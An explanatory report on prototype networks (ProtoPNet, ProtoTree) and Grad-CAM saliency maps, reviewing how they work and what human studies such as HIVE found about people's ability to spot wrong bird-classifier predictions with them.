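# Prototype networks and saliency maps in human debugging studies

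## How do prototype networks and saliency maps explain a prediction?

Prototype networks and saliency maps are two ways to show people why an image classifier made a prediction. A prototype network such as ProtoPNet compares parts of a new photograph with patches of its training photographs, adds up the similarities for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Researchers call ProtoPNet interpretable by design because the patches and the sum are meant to serve as the explanation. A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. It is a post hoc explanation, meaning that software computes it after the prediction, for a network that was not designed to be interpretable.

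Most experiments on whether either method helps people find faults use photographs of birds. The CUB-200-2011 dataset (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, roughly 60 of each, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. Similar species often differ only in a stripe near the eye or the colour of the throat, which suits methods that work with parts. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) chose birds for *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, partly because non-experts find the species hard to tell apart and so have to rely on the explanation. Caltech, which distributes the dataset, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which most image networks are first trained, so accuracy figures on CUB may be a little high.

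### From a photograph to a grid of vectors

Both methods start from the last grid inside a convolutional neural network. The network slides filters, which are small blocks of numbers, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and sums the products, so an early filter may give a high value at edges and a low one elsewhere. Each of the many later layers slides its own filters over the previous layer's results. Over these layers, the grid shrinks and the filters respond to more complex patterns. In the ProtoPNet experiments, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell lines up with a block of 32 by 32 pixels and holds a vector, which is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

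The same grid can also be divided into feature maps. Each feature map is a 7 by 7 array of one filter's responses. The first, for example, contains the first number from every cell. ProtoPNet uses the vectors, while Grad-CAM, the saliency method that matters most here, uses the feature maps.

An ordinary classifier passes the grid through further layers to produce one score per class. Even someone who inspects the weights of those layers can't tell from them why one sparrow class scored higher than another.

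### ProtoPNet, step by step

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018; final conference version 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, which keeps the convolutional layers of a standard network and adds a layer of part prototypes. A part prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid the convolutional layers output. Each class has ten prototypes, so the 200 species in CUB have 2,000.

For a new photograph, the network takes a prototype and computes its squared distance to the vector in each of the 49 cells: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up. Call the result d². The network then converts each distance into a similarity score:

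similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so the result depends on how strongly the pattern occurs at its best match in the image, regardless of where that match is.

With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1.0 gives a score of about 0.69, and a distance of 0.1 gives log(1.1 / 0.1001), or about 2.40. At 0.01 the score is about 4.61, and a perfect match scores 9.21. Because the score rises steeply as the distance nears zero, one near-perfect match can outweigh several fair ones. Chen and colleagues show a clay-coloured sparrow whose head scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) treat 4 or more as very high in practice, though they doubt in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*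 that the score tracks what people find similar.

The last step is a weighted sum. Suppose there were only these two species, with two prototypes each:

| Part prototype | Squared distance to closest cell | Similarity score | Weight towards its own class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1 |
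| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 3.0 | 0.29 | 1 |

If prototypes count only towards their own class, the clay-coloured sparrow gets 3.09 points and the Brewer's sparrow 0.98. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, converts these to 89% and 11%. The design is attractive because a person can work out from the table that about four fifths of the lead comes from the head.

For each of the ten prototypes of a class, the real display shows the patch, the training photograph it comes from, a heatmap of the matching region in the new photograph, the similarity score and the weight. To find the patch, software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the training photograph and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

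### How the prototypes come about

Nobody labels heads or wings. Chen and colleagues train the network from species labels alone, in three stages.

In the first stage they adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together so as to minimise

cross-entropy + λ₁ · clustering loss + λ₂ · separation loss

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The clustering loss is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training photograph and any prototype of its own class, averaged over all training photographs. The separation loss is the negative of the same average for prototypes of the other classes. For example, a photograph whose smallest squared distance is 0.1 to a prototype of its own class and 1.0 to a prototype of another class contributes 0.1 to the clustering loss and −1.0 to the separation loss. Training reduces both losses,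 which moves the photograph's best-matching cell towards a prototype of its class and moves its cells away from prototypes of other classes. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each of these two losses counts. During this stage, the class weights stay fixed at 1 from a prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class.

The second stage is projection. A prototype vector learned in training may not correspond to any part of a photograph, which would leave nothing to display. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same class, so each prototype becomes the network's encoding of a real patch.

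Moving the prototypes could change the predictions, but a theorem in the paper limits this effect. If projection moves the prototypes only a little, the score of the correct class falls by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no wrong class's score rises by more than that. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how large a move the theorem allows. With ten prototypes per class, the limit is between 6.9 and 8.1 points, so a correct prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only if the correct class leads the runner-up by about 14 to 16 points. That is a wide margin on a scale where 4 is a very good match, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

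The third stage of training refits only the class weights, with a penalty that moves the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to from −0.5 to nearly zero. The penalty is meant to make the network classify a bird by what it resembles and rely less on reasoning of the form "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a finch".

None of this lowers accuracy much. On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNets scored between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the convolutional layers underneath, while the corresponding ordinary networks scored between 74.6% and 82.3%. The largest loss from switching was 3.5 points. Later researchers have changed some details. For instance, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replace the distance with an angle between vectors and find that training then depends much less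 on the choice of settings.

### ProtoTree

Two thousand prototypes are a lot to look through. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) cuts the number to about 202 by placing the prototypes in a binary decision tree called ProtoTree. Each node holds one prototype. The network finds the cell in the photograph closest to that prototype, at distance d, and sends the image to the right with weight exp(−d) and to the left with the remainder. At a distance of 0.1, the weight to the right is about 0.90; at 1.0, it is only 0.37. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight with which the image reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the prediction is the weighted average over all leaves. The explanation can show only the most probable path, which gives the same answer as the whole tree on 99.9%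 of test images and takes 8.3 decisions on average, never more than nine. For example, a path might explain a prediction of Scarlet Tanager with three decisions: red chest present, black wing present, black stripe near the eye absent. If the prediction is wrong, a person can go back along the path to look for the node that caused the error. ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB, against 79.2% for a ProtoPNet, but the comparison somewhat favors ProtoTree because its convolutional layers were larger and had already been trained on a big collection of plant and animal photographs.

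### Grad-CAM

Prototype networks have to be built and trained as such. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name, works on almost any convolutional network as it stands. It has two steps. For a class with score y and a feature map A_k, the software first computes the gradient at each cell, which is the rate at which y would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. The average of these gradients over the cells is the weight of the map:

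α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

where Z is the number of cells. The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k(i, j))

In a small example, two feature maps, A and B, each cover a grid of four cells. The gradients average 0.5 for A and −0.2 for B, so a stronger response in A raises the class score and a stronger response in B lowers it.

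| Cell | Map A | Map B | 0.5 · A − 0.2 · B | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

This becomes a warm-colored patch in the top left corner when it is enlarged to the size of the photograph. Real maps are also coarse, and they have 14 by 14 cells for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most.

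The heatmap approximates what the network does. Selvaraju and colleagues checked it against occlusion, which measures how far the class score drops when a patch of the image is covered. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, which was higher than for the older methods in the comparison but still low.

Even an accurate heatmap also fails to show which feature of the highlighted region the network responded to. If the warm patch lies on a bird's throat, the network may have responded to the throat's colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers, and the heatmap would be the same in each case. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the designers of ProtoPNet, has made this criticism. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two essentially identical heatmaps for one photograph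 of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The example is a little unfair to Grad-CAM, which does separate classes that occupy different places. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog". But the criticism probably holds when the network is choosing between two species of sparrow, because both classes correspond to the same bird in the picture.

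### Two jobs called debugging

Researchers use "debugging" for two different tasks. In the first, a person sees a photograph, the network's answer and an explanation, and has to judge whether that single answer is correct without knowing the true label. The second is to find and remove a cue that makes many predictions wrong. Such a cue is typically a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class, such as a watermark or a background.

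*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every training photograph of the Crested Auklet, a seabird, contains a small blue square. The network learns to rely on the square, so it misclassifies auklets without one and classifies an albatross with one as an auklet.

People who are good at judging whether a prediction is correct may not be good at finding confounders. The confounded network correctly labels an auklet with a blue square as "auklet", so a person judging that one prediction should accept it, even though the network relied on the square. Many wrong predictions, meanwhile, have no confounder behind them. Selvaraju and colleagues drew heatmaps for photographs that a network had misclassified and concluded that some of the failures came from ambiguities in the classification task. In such cases, a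 person should distrust the prediction but has no confounder to remove.

The same paper has an early example of the second job. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, so the researchers suspected that the network was using gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It then reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

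In this example a heatmap led to a repair, but the researchers had to supply much of the diagnosis themselves. The heatmap highlighted the face. The researchers guessed that the problem was gender, rather than age, glasses or a surgical cap, and then confirmed it by counting. They were experts examining their own network, and gender is among the first things anyone would suspect in a dataset of doctors and nurses, so a confounder that nobody had thought of would be a harder test.

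### The claim of transparency

Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet as an alternative to saliency maps and other post hoc methods, which in their view do not explain how a network actually reaches its decisions. They called ProtoPNet interpretable because it has "a transparent reasoning process". Rudin argued more generally that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original network everywhere, since if it did, the explanation could replace the network. Anyone who debugs with such an explanation therefore has to troubleshoot both the network and the explanation. With a prototype network, they only have to troubleshoot the network, because the similarities it shows are the numbers it adds up to make a prediction.

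For judging a single prediction, the hope was that errors would show. Each match pairs a region of the new photograph with a patch from a known species, so a person has something to check that a heatmap does not offer, and if the patches do not look alike, that is a reason to reject the answer. (The patch still does not reveal whether colour, shape or texture produced the match, as Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) noted in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*.)

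The case looked even stronger for finding confounders. Bontempelli and colleagues observe that a confounder can influence a ProtoPNet's output only if some prototype responds to it, so a list of the prototypes covers every confounder the model uses. Someone who goes through the list should find the blue square without having suspected it beforehand or waiting for a misclassified albatross. For example, in a ProtoTree for CUB, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert found a node that separated the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. As recently as 2025, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues wrote in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that users can easily identify flaws in a ProtoPNet, and that the difficulty lies in fixing them, which normally means retraining.

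People need to inspect the prototypes because the training procedure does nothing to keep a confounder out. If a blue square appears in every auklet photograph and in no others, a prototype of the square keeps both the clustering loss and the separation loss low, as a good prototype does. Neither loss depends on whether the patch shows any part of a bird. Chen and colleagues automatically prune some background prototypes, but their rule selects prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes. The blue square's nearest patches would all come from auklet photographs, so it would not be pruned.

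The claim of transparency therefore depends on what people can see in the patches. *This looks like what?*, a survey of the field by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), lists three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction, as the formulas above show. The third depends on the viewer and has had far less scrutiny. Of the 53 papers in the survey, 45 present methods and three analyse existing ones. Chen and colleagues supported their case with worked examples and a comparison to how ornithologists and radiologists explain their judgements. Kim and colleagues say their 2021 experiments were, to their knowledge, the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

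## Can people tell correct predictions from wrong ones with either explanation?

Kim and colleagues built HIVE to answer this question. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions they saw, whatever the explanation method. They did better with ProtoPNet than with Grad-CAM on one task and worse on the other. The way the researchers displayed the explanations probably accounts for part of both differences.

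Each study tested one explanation method on one task. Eleven studies used CUB and eight used ImageNet. The methods included Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet is interpretable by design but displays a heatmap. It computes the evidence for a class separately in many small regions of the image and adds up the results, so its heatmap, unlike Grad-CAM's, shows the values used to make the prediction.

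The participants lived in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate of at least 98%. On average, they rated their machine learning experience between "have heard about" and "know the basics".

### The two tasks

In the agreement task, a person sees one prediction with its explanation and says whether the prediction is correct. Each participant judged ten photographs in random order, five that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They answered on a four-point scale from confident that the prediction was incorrect to confident that it was correct. The wrong predictions matter most because an explanation is of little use to people if it convinces them every time.

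In the distinction task, a person sees explanations for four candidate classes and picks the correct class. The candidates are the network's four highest-scoring classes if it classified the photograph correctly, or its three highest-scoring classes and the true class if it did not. The task tests whether the explanation for the correct class looks more convincing than the other three.

Kim and colleagues scored people's answers because earlier research suggested that people's reports of their own trust are unreliable. They also hid the species names so that people could not use what they already knew about birds.

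Because the class names were hidden, a person who saw only a photograph and the words "class 1" would have no basis for judging the prediction, so the researchers left out a condition without explanations. They compared the results with random guessing instead, which gives 50% accuracy in the agreement task and 25% in the distinction task.

Each study used ten sets of photographs, with five people seeing each set, so that a few odd photographs would not determine the outcome.

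### Judging one prediction at a time

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on correct predictions and on incorrect ones. Someone who calls every prediction correct gets 100% on the correct ones and 0% on the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The results of the agreement task on CUB were:

| Explanation | Accuracy on correct predictions | Accuracy on incorrect predictions | Balanced accuracy |
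|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 32.8% | 52.6% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 46.4% | 59.8% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 37.2% | 51.6% |
| Grad-CAM with three example photographs | 83.2% | 36.8% | 60.0% |
| BagNet with three example photographs | 83.6% | 44.4% | 64.0% |

Without example photographs, people recognised correct predictions about equally well with Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, but they rejected more of the wrong ones with ProtoPNet (46.4%) than with Grad-CAM (32.8%). Their average rating on the four-point scale also fell more with ProtoPNet, from 3.0 for correct predictions to 2.4 for wrong ones, compared with a fall from 2.9 to 2.8 with Grad-CAM.

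ProtoPNet leads Grad-CAM by 7.2 points in balanced accuracy, but with 50 people per group, some of that gap could be luck. Kim and colleagues publish standard deviations but no standard errors for the gaps between methods, so the standard errors in this report are rough estimates calculated from those deviations. A standard error is how much a result would typically shift if the study were repeated with another 50 people per group, and researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors.

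On wrong predictions, the gap is 13.6 points with a standard error of about 6. For balanced accuracy, the standard error depends on the correlation between people's scores on correct and wrong predictions. If the scores are uncorrelated, it is about 3.9 points, and the lead is a little under two standard errors. But someone who readily accepts correct predictions probably accepts wrong ones readily too, so a high score on one tends to come with a low score on the other, and balanced accuracy varies less from person to person. The published figures for ProtoTree imply that this effect is strong. If it is equally strong for the other methods, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the lead is nearly three standard errors. The lead is therefore probably real for these photographs, although the calculation ignores how much the result might change with others.

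Kim and colleagues give ProtoTree's agreement score as 53.6% in their text, but the two figures in their table average 51.6%. The numbers should match, since every participant judged five correct and five wrong predictions. The conclusion is the same either way, because even 53.6% is not significantly above 50% (p = 0.10). In another version of the task, participants picked the first step of the tree that they disagreed with, and the score was 52.8%. Participants did understand decision trees in general, answering 86.5% of the questions correctly on a simple tree for classifying fruit.

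ProtoPNet has an advantage in this task that has little to do with its reasoning. Its explanation includes training photographs of the predicted species, so participants can ignore the patches and compare one bird with another. Grad-CAM shows only the new photograph and a heatmap. The supplementary material for *HIVE* therefore repeats the Grad-CAM and BagNet studies with three example photographs of the predicted class beside the heatmap. Balanced accuracy rose to 60.0% with Grad-CAM and 64.0% with BagNet, which eliminated ProtoPNet's lead.

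With Grad-CAM, people's accuracy rose by 10.8 points on correct predictions but only 4.0 points on wrong ones, so they were still 9.6 points better at catching errors with ProtoPNet. However, this difference is only about 1.6 standard errors.

The study did not include a group that saw the example photographs without a heatmap, so it is impossible to know whether the heatmaps contributed anything to the 60.0%. The reason for leaving out a condition without explanations does not apply to such a group, because its participants could have used the photographs to judge predictions even with the names hidden.

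There is some reason to doubt that people could tell correct predictions from wrong ones using the heatmaps. According to the supplement, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap lies on the bird for 92% of correct predictions on CUB and 83% of wrong ones, so a heatmap for a wrong prediction usually looks sensible. The researchers also used three automatic measures to score how well the heatmaps covered the object, and found almost no correlation between these scores and people's confidence in the prediction.

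To see what these scores would mean in practice, one has to allow for the fact that half of the predictions in the study were wrong. The ProtoPNet in the study classifies 79.9% of the CUB test photographs correctly. Suppose that people reviewed 1,000 of its predictions and accepted correct and wrong ones at the same rates as the participants did. They would catch 93 of the 201 errors, but they would also reject 214 of the 799 correct answers. Of the predictions they accepted, 84% would be correct, compared with 80% if nobody checked anything. With Grad-CAM and no example photographs, the improvement would be from 81% to 82%. (People might well accept more if they noticed that errors were rare, in which case they would also catch fewer of them.)

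Kim and colleagues call the readiness to accept wrong predictions confirmation bias, and they argue that explanations make people trust a prediction whether or not it is right. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, where participants accepted 55.2% of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with BagNet. However, the studies do not show that the explanations caused this. The networks are right about two thirds to four fifths of the time on their test photographs, so it is fairly reasonable for participants to assume that a prediction is probably right. Measuring the effect of the explanations would require a comparison with people who saw none.

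### Picking the correct class out of four

In the distinction task, people did better with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet. The table gives the results on CUB. For the heatmap methods, the researchers also tested forward prediction, in which people guess the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

| Explanation | Picked the true class, network correct | Picked the true class, network wrong | Guessed the network's output, network correct | Guessed the network's output, network wrong |
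|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

When the network classified a photograph correctly, people's accuracy with Grad-CAM and with ProtoPNet differed by 16.7 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. But when the network was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the true class 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

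Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet only on correct predictions, so nobody knows how people would have done with it on wrong ones. ProtoPNet's explanations are long and each question in this task needs four of them, so the researchers cut the number of photographs from ten to four and dropped the wrong predictions. The ProtoPNet studies still took people 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM studies.

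This omission matters for debugging because, when the network is right, its preferred class is also the true class. A person can then succeed by identifying the network's preference without judging whether it is right. The Grad-CAM results suggest that many participants did this. On wrong predictions, they identified the network's answer 53.6% of the time and the true class 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps often revealed the network's choice but didn't help people see that it was wrong.

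The colours of the heatmaps may explain why the ranking of the two methods changed between the tasks. For the distinction task, the researchers put the four Grad-CAM heatmaps for a photograph on a common scale. This preserved their differences in intensity, so the network's preferred class could stand out as the brightest. For the agreement task, they rescaled the single heatmap on its own, which removed this cue by making a weak heatmap look much like a strong one. With ProtoPNet, people had no such cue in either task, because the researchers had removed the similarity scores.

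The BagNet results give some reason to doubt this explanation. BagNet always predicts the class with the most evidence in its heatmap, so people only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps to guess its output. They did so 50.4% of the time when the network was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that BagNet's heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to the human eye, which suggests that a cue in the display can be too faint for people to use.

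ProtoTree's 33.8% is hard to compare with the other results because its participants did a different task. The tree has 511 nodes, and the researchers had found in trials among themselves that a full explanation was overwhelming. They instead showed participants the path down to the last two decisions and asked them to judge whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph. The two answers together led to one of four classes, and participants did only slightly better than guessing.

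On ImageNet, the researchers ran the distinction task with and without the class names. With Grad-CAM, people picked the true class for 51.2% of the correctly classified photographs when the names were hidden and 49.2% when they were visible. With BagNet, the figures were 38.4% and 34.8%. Kim and colleagues suspect that scores fell despite the extra information because people who knew the names preferred whichever heatmap best covered the named object, which is a poor guide to the correct class.

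### Was the comparison fair?

The methods explained different networks. Grad-CAM ran on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 81.0% accuracy on CUB. The ProtoPNet used a smaller ResNet-34 and had 1,669 prototypes left after pruning, with 79.9% accuracy. BagNet reached 74.2% and ProtoTree 81.7%. The Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet networks have similar accuracies, but two networks rarely make exactly the same mistakes, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. Part of the difference in results between the methods could therefore come from the errors each group saw.

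The distinction task used four photographs for ProtoPNet and ten for Grad-CAM, but only five of the Grad-CAM photographs had correct predictions. Each person therefore contributed five answers to the 71.2%, compared with four for ProtoPNet, so the difference in the number of photographs matters less than it seems.

The changes to ProtoPNet's display are a bigger problem. According to the supplement, the researchers removed the activation maps, similarity scores, class weights and class totals, and shuffled the prototypes, which ProtoPNet normally lists from most to least similar. They did this because participants had to rate how similar each patch was to its match before they answered, and the scores or the order would have influenced those ratings.

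By hiding the numbers, the researchers removed the part of ProtoPNet that is transparent by construction. Participants saw the patches but not how much each one counted or what they added up to. There is a good argument for hiding them, because anyone who saw the totals could name the network's preferred class without looking at the birds, and on a wrong prediction the totals would point to the wrong class. But the same argument applies to the brightness of the Grad-CAM heatmaps, which the researchers kept, so the distinction task favours Grad-CAM in this respect.

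The study design may also have helped ProtoPNet. People had to rate every match, which made them look at each part of the explanation, while nobody had to study a heatmap that closely. This could have made people more critical in the agreement task, though no study has checked this.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) also object to the missing scores. Among other criticisms of HIVE, they consider it too small because it tests only two prototype networks, on one dataset. This is fair, and Kim and colleagues list the 50 participants per study as a limitation, which they accepted to cover four methods.

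People use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, and one person's "somewhat similar" can be another's "similar". This makes the similarity ratings and the average confidence ratings less reliable. It affects the accuracy figures less, because they depend only on whether a person leaned towards "correct" or "incorrect".

Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE uses class labels to measure the quality of prototypes, despite no evidence that participants knew the fine distinctions between 200 bird species. But Kim's team wanted participants who lacked this knowledge, so the objection is better read as a limit on who the results apply to. An ornithologist might notice an identifying wing bar in a patch that a layperson would miss.

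The criticism of the rectangular patches is stronger, because ProtoPNet's rectangle can cover much more than the region that matched. Davoodi and colleagues show a case in which the network responded to the background but the rectangle also included part of the subject. Someone who sees such a patch will naturally compare the wrong thing. HIVE used the rectangles because they are the default display, so the fault lies at least as much with ProtoPNet. A related complaint is that HIVE assumes each prototype makes sense on its own, when some show only meaningless background.

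Their last criticism is that HIVE splits the prototypes up by class, which they call completely opposite to how many prototype networks work. That overstates the problem for ProtoPNet, which also separates its prototypes by class, though the criticism applies better to networks that share prototypes between classes. Kim's team says nobody can be expected to read the explanations for all 200 species, so they showed one class in the agreement task and four in the distinction task.

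People did much better when Davoodi and colleagues restored relative scores in their own experiment, but the task was to predict the network's decision, not to judge whether it was right.

### Later studies with the same tasks

Other researchers have since reused HIVE's tasks with newer prototype methods. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) keeps an ordinary trained network and replaces its last layers with ones that supply prototypes. In its user study, 60 people per dataset answered an agreement question about 20 photographs each. On CUB, they recognised 80.7% of the correct predictions and 42.7% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 61.7%. People rejected 55.3% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet, but on CUB they accepted more than half, as people had in HIVE. The paper's claim that participants were less overconfident than random guessing would be therefore holds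 on ImageNet but not on CUB.

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) adds prototypes to a trained network without changing its predictions. It multiplies the vectors in the last grid by a matrix trained so that each number in a vector responds to one distinct kind of patch. It then multiplies the class weights by the inverse of that matrix, which cancels out the change. With these explanations, 60 people recognised 61.1% of the correct predictions on CUB and 29.4% of the wrong ones. They accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones, and their balanced accuracy was about 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On ImageNet it was about 54%.

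Both papers print their results next to HIVE's figures for ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM. Differences of a few points mean little, because their participants came from a different website than HIVE's and judged different photographs. Participants across the studies had difficulty recognising errors.

In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made the distinction task harder in one respect by showing people the explanations for only the two highest-scoring classes. People had to say which class the network had predicted. With ProtoPNet, they were right 51.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. With a modified version that shows several example patches for each prototype, they were right 62.1% of the time. The group includes Chen and Rudin, two of ProtoPNet's designers.

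The ProtoPNet result suggests a different interpretation of the 54.5% from HIVE. HIVE's participants may mostly have been ruling out the two least similar birds and guessing between the remaining two, which would make them right half the time, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The results of the newest study, *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026), point in the opposite direction from HIVE's on both tasks. It was a pilot with 33 people, each of whom saw every method, so differences between groups of people could not distort the comparison. Its prototype network, ProtoViT, replaces convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every part of the image can influence every other part.

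In the agreement task, balanced accuracy was 64.6% with Grad-CAM and 54.7% with ProtoViT. With Grad-CAM, people rejected 57.1% of the wrong predictions, the only result above half in any of these CUB studies. Tomczyk and colleagues had no obvious motive to favour Grad-CAM, since they were proposing a different method, which scored 53.4%.

In the distinction task, when the network was correct, people picked the right class 54.0% of the time with ProtoViT and 49.0% with Grad-CAM. The pilot also covers wrong predictions, which HIVE left out. When the network was wrong, people picked the true class 24.5% of the time with ProtoViT, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing, and 32.0% with Grad-CAM.

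All of these numbers are uncertain because each person judged only three photographs per method in each task. The 24.5%, for example, is 12 answers out of 49. The 95% intervals for balanced accuracy overlap, running from 56% to 73% for Grad-CAM and from 45% to 65% for ProtoViT. The pilot is too small to overturn HIVE's ranking, but it makes it less likely that either kind of explanation has a general advantage. It also doesn't support the idea that prototypes would have done better on the wrong predictions that HIVE skipped.

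### How much people valued the explanations

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well they understood the method, on a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good. The average rating was 3.7 after participants read the introduction and 3.8 after they did the task, but it fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. One participant wrote, "I was surprised that my score was not very much higher than random guessing." Several others had also expected to do better, and nobody reported having expected to do worse.

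The drop was largest for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, where the average rating in the agreement task fell from 3.9 to 3.0. For ProtoPNet on CUB, the average in the same task fell from 4.0 to 3.7. People who had accepted more than half of the network's errors still rated their understanding of it as close to good, so users' feeling that they understand an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation works.

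At the end, the researchers asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for participants to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points more for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points more for a self-driving car. They had already seen their scores when they answered, and in many cases the explanations had barely helped them.

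Some participants wrote that without an explanation they would have no way to question the model when it was wrong, and that this mattered more as the stakes rose. Others did not care how the model worked and would have switched for a gain of one point. The exact numbers don't mean much, because the answers are hypothetical and the question's wording more or less leads people to name a figure above their current model's accuracy. But if the numbers are even roughly right, many people would accept the loss of accuracy from using a prototype network, which was at most 3.5 points in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

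## Can people predict what the model will decide?

Forward prediction, or guessing a model's output, is a different skill from judging whether that output is correct. Someone who understands the network that relied on a blue square will expect it to label an albatross as an auklet when the image contains the square. That prediction is correct even though the label is wrong. An ornithologist can recognize that the label is wrong without knowing why the network produced it.

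Predicting a model's decisions is useful for debugging because a person who can do it on new images can work out where the model will fail. But they may still not notice when a particular decision is wrong. Many of HIVE's participants could tell what the network had chosen but not that the choice was wrong.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for, most of them with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its coefficients, but its predictions were the same in every version. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely than the others, even where doing so would have helped them.

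The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting these errors than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected information overload, and in a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the difference. Prototype networks could well cause the same problem, since ten pairs of bird patches are much more to take in than two coefficients, but a study of apartment prices can't show whether they do.

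### Reading the decision off ten prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues report the highest forward prediction scores for prototype networks. They trained six prototype networks on three datasets: the CUB bird dataset, a collection of 196 car models, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives from ImageNet. They then recruited people on Mechanical Turk for three kinds of experiment, which tested whether the prototypes made sense, whether the matched patches looked alike, and whether people could follow the final decision. Workers first had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers included questions with known answers to catch careless workers.

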